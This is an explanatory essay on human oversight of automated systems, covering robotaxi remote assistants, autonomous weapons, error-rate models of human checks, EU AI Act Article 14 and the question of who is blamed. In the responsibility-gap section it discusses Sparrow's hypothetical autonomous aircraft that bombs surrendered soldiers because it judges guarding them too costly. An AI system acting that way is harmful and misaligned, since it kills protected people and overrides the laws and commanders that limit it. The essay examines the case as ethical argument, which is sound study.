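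Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Today's remote assistants can similarly draw on years of ordinary driving. Some of their tasks are already too rare to practise on the job. For example, Waymo's agents had only ever moved a stopped car off a fast road with the tool for doing so in training.

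Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. If operators spent one working day in ten on a simulator, a company would need about 11% more operators.

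She also explained when to do without a person. The system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response because a person would be too slow. If that response cannot be made reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

### Speed, broken links and labour costs

The military argument for removing people starts from the same problem of speed. Sparrow (2007) sets it out in *Killer Robots*, although he opposes autonomous weapons. He expected that people would soon be too slow to make the decisions needed in some kinds of combat, especially in the air. Weapons that waited for human approval would then lose to autonomous ones. Once one country had autonomous weapons, every other country would have a strong incentive to get them too.

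Speed is a good reason to automate reactions, but many important decisions come earlier. A car has to brake for a child by itself, but a person can decide hours beforehand to keep the fleet off the road in a snowstorm. A commander can limit where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, though civilians may enter the area afterward. The prediction of an arms race explains why countries may remove people from the decision, but it doesn't show that doing so is safe or right. It also assumes that countries can't agree on limits and enforce them.

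Sparrow's second practical argument is that enemies can jam or destroy the radio link between a weapon and its operator. Civilian links fail too, as they apparently did in Wuhan, so a machine has to be able to operate alone for a while, though human help can still be useful whenever the link works. The choice is harder with armed drones, because if a drone calls off its attack whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link.

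Labour costs are the third argument. At one robot per operator, a million robots in constant use would need 4.2 million full-time operators, more than twice Amazon's workforce. But most of the saving comes from having each operator supervise more robots, long before the last operator is removed. The table assumes that an operator costs $40 an hour.

| Machines per operator on duty | Operator cost per machine-hour |
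|---|---|
| 1 | $40 |
| 10 | $4 |
| 40 | $1 |
| 400 | $0.10 |

Removing the last operator from a fleet of 400 saves only ten cents per machine-hour. Labour costs are therefore a strong argument against having one operator per machine, but a weak one against keeping a few people for a large fleet. A company with three cars in a city can't spread the cost over a large fleet, so its one operator costs more than $13 per car-hour.

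### A supervisor in name only

A supervisor who can't supervise effectively may do harm if others take fewer precautions because a human is supervising. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument about software that helps officials make decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

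Green found little evidence that people could provide any of these protections reliably. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

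He argues that these policies also make it easier to adopt bad software and blame front-line staff for its errors. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Remote assistants do a different job from judges reading risk scores. They can often see what the machine has got wrong, such as a shadow it has classed as an obstacle. Green also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

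Green also doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. Before using the software, agencies would have to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. For a robotaxi company, this could mean showing how often its remote staff catch the cars' errors. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey seems to have published a test of this.

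### What people can still contribute

People can sometimes handle situations that nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that engineers are wrong to treat variation in how people work as a defect, because training, procedures and automation depend on people adapting them to the circumstances. Bainbridge also noted that written procedures can't cover every case. But she found that people solve problems much better without time pressure. An operator is therefore more likely to help a car that has stopped safely than one approaching roadworks at 60 mph.

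A person can also notice when the same software fault affects a whole fleet. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes, thousands of cars with the same software can repeat the same one. If 4,000 cars each meet a rare situation once a year, the fleet meets it about 11 times a day. Someone who spots the pattern early and suspends the service could prevent thousands of repeats. One person could do this for the whole fleet, so this argument for keeping a human doesn't require a low ratio of cars to supervisors. Software could look for such patterns too, but its designers would have to know roughly what to look for.

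People can also refuse to act on what a machine reports. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, and he had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the faulty system. An operator who has no such reason can do little better than guess when to refuse.

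Operators can also override a machine that is right. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, and emergency pumps started automatically. The operators thought there was too much water and switched the pumps off. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

### When a human check reduces errors

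A human check is worthwhile if it prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose a machine gets a share p of its actions wrong. A person checks every action, catches a share d of the errors and mistakenly changes a share f of the correct actions. The error rate after the check is:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the errors the person misses, and the second is the correct actions the person spoils. The check reduces errors only if:

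pd > (1 − p)f

The table uses invented values of 80% for d and 0.5% for f.

| Machine's error rate alone | Errors the person misses | Correct actions the person spoils | Error rate with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00% | 0.48% | 1.48% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| 0.62% | 0.12% | 0.50% | 0.62% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.50% | 0.52% |

The check reduces errors when the machine's error rate is above f/(d + f), about 0.62%, and increases them when it is below that. The person is equally skilled in the first and last rows, but in the last row there are far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct actions to spoil. When the machine's error rate falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the error rate with the check falls by only a quarter.

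d probably falls as the machine improves, because people are bad at noticing rare errors. If d drops to 40%, the crossover rises to about 1.2%. In Green's examples, the London police probably had a low d and the American judges a high f.

Reducing f can make the check useful again. If requiring operators to confirm each override reduced f to 0.05% without affecting d, the crossover would drop to about 0.06%. The machine in the last row would then have an error rate of 0.07% with the check, compared with 0.1% alone. Confirming overrides would take extra time, which an operator with many machines may not have.

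### Asking only in doubtful cases

A machine that asks for help only when it is unsure can benefit from a person even if its overall error rate is very low. A machine with an error rate of 0.1% makes 100 errors in 100,000 actions. Suppose it asks for help with the 1,000 actions it is least sure of, and 80 of the errors are among them. At the original values of d and f, the person catches 64 of those errors and spoils about 5 of the 920 correct actions.

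That leaves about 41 errors: 16 that the person missed, 5 that the person caused and 20 that the machine never asked about. There would be 100 errors without any help and about 520 if the person checked everything. Asking selectively also reduces the person's work by 99%.

The benefit depends on the machine being unsure about the actions it gets wrong. If the person checked 1,000 actions chosen at random, there would be only about one error among them, and the person would spoil about five correct actions while trying to catch it. Doubtful cases may also be harder for people. If the person caught 60% of the errors in these cases (d) and spoiled 5% of the correct actions (f), they would catch 48 errors and cause 46, a net reduction of only two. Better operators also can't catch the 20 errors that the machine didn't ask about.

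### How bad each mistake is

The calculation so far counts every mistake equally, but some are much worse than others. A person who checks all 100,000 actions catches 80 errors and spoils about 500 correct actions. Checking is still worthwhile if the average caught error would have done more than about six times as much harm as the average spoiled action. For example, almost everyone would accept making cars wait unnecessarily 500 times to prevent 80 collisions.

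The argument for removing the person is stronger if the person's own mistakes are dangerous. In Austin, a car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. A designer could prevent this by letting people stop the machine but never overrule its decision to stop. But someone would then have to fetch a car that stopped for a shadow. Stopping a machine can also cause harm, as it did when the Three Mile Island operators switched off the pumps.

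### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text that INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, including:

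- remain aware that they may rely too much on the system (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The full wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the system to halt "in a safe state", so a stop button alone is not enough for a drone in the air or a surgical robot halfway through a cut.

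Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't limit the number of machines per operator. It specifies a number of people only for systems that identify someone from their body, for example by face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

It will be difficult to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for judging effectiveness, or for deciding when overseers are sufficiently aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Green reports that training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. One possible test would be to plant errors among ordinary cases and measure d and f.

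The human oversight requirement doesn't apply yet. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists it among the duties the EU postponed in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 14 will directly affect few of the machines in the previous sections. It may apply to some surgical robots, because medical devices were on the Act's original list of products. The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, and it exempts purely military systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the July law also amended the EU's machinery rules, so it is less clear whether Article 14 will apply to warehouse robots.

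### Who takes the blame

An operator with little control over a machine can still get most of the blame when it fails. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and early headlines blamed human error, but other people had created the conditions for the operators' mistakes. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

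Elish also applies the idea to the Tempe crash, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The case also shows the idea's limits, because an operator can deserve part of the blame, and this driver could have watched the road instead of a phone.

A higher supervision ratio can make the mismatch worse. Someone supervising forty machines can give each one little attention, but the records will still show who was on duty. Companies could accept liability for what their machines do. The law can also protect the individual. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how a car drives itself.

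### The responsibility gap

Removing the operator also removes the scapegoat, but then there may be nobody to hold responsible. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. He asks whom a court should try for this war crime, and rejects three answers:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned buyers about the risk, and they can't control or predict what a machine will do once it learns from experience.
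- **The commander.** It is unfair to punish someone for a choice that the machine made.
- **The machine.** Punishment requires the ability to suffer, which he doubts machines will ever have in the relevant sense.

Sparrow also holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

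Sparrow's argument depends on the machine's choices really being its own. In a later essay, Arkin, a roboticist who defends military robots, writes that he doesn't use "autonomy" to mean free will. If a drone only follows its programming in an area its commander chose, the commander seems as responsible as one who orders an artillery barrage. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007, so the gap he describes is mainly a problem for future machines.

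Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Because this person would have volunteered, the proposal would answer the complaint that punishing the commander is unfair. But Sparrow also believes that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know the reasons for the killing, and a volunteer may not be able to give those reasons.

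Other philosophers reject the argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead considers whether there could be reasons to punish the machines.

Sparrow thinks requiring human approval avoids the responsibility gap only for a while. A pilot may approve an attack because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the computer is wrong, it is again unclear who is responsible. The pilot could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

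### Machines that kill

Arkin believes that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating civilians or their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

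Arkin argues that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and wouldn't act out of fear, anger or revenge. It could have better sensors and combine more information than a person can. It might also avoid the human tendency to twist new evidence to fit expectations, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could report war crimes. In the survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines didn't agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

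Arkin claims only that robots could do better than people, not that they would be perfect. If they did do better, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious argument, but he compares real soldiers with robots that didn't exist when he wrote. Arkin acknowledges that researchers still had to turn the laws of war into something a machine could apply, and to develop sensors and software that could reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. DARPA's swarm exercises avoided the problem of telling them apart by using printed markers as targets.

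Several of his advantages also don't require the robot to make the decision. The operator of a remotely controlled robot is usually out of danger and doesn't need to shoot first. Better sensors can inform a person's decision, and a robot that reports war crimes doesn't need a weapon. A lower error rate might not save lives if it encouraged armies to attack more often. If robots made half as many mistakes per attack but carried out three times as many attacks, the total number of mistakes would rise by 50%.

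Removing fear and anger would also remove a soldier's reluctance to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, only 15% of whom had fired at enemy positions, although historians have questioned those figures. A soldier who hesitates can also refuse to fire on civilians, even if a general may see the reluctance as a weakness. A robot would refuse an unlawful order only if its software identified the order as unlawful, and the government that controls the software might remove the restriction on obeying such orders.

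The objection from dignity would apply even if robots never made a mistake. In a 2007 paper, Sparrow argues that we owe it to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. He later concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the philosophical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics claim, but he still considers it strong enough to support a ban.

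A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, since killing someone with an artillery shell or a missile doesn't show them respect either. Sparrow could answer that somebody aims the shell, but the gun crew may know nothing about the people it will hit. The disagreement, which better technology can't settle, is about whether the way a decision is made can itself wrong the victim or whether only the result matters.

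If the objection is right, having a person merely press "approve" doesn't answer it. An operator who approves an attack every three seconds makes 1,200 decisions an hour and can't seriously consider any of them. If a proper decision takes two minutes, one person can make at most 30 an hour, however many weapons they supervise. US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but sets no minimum time for a decision.
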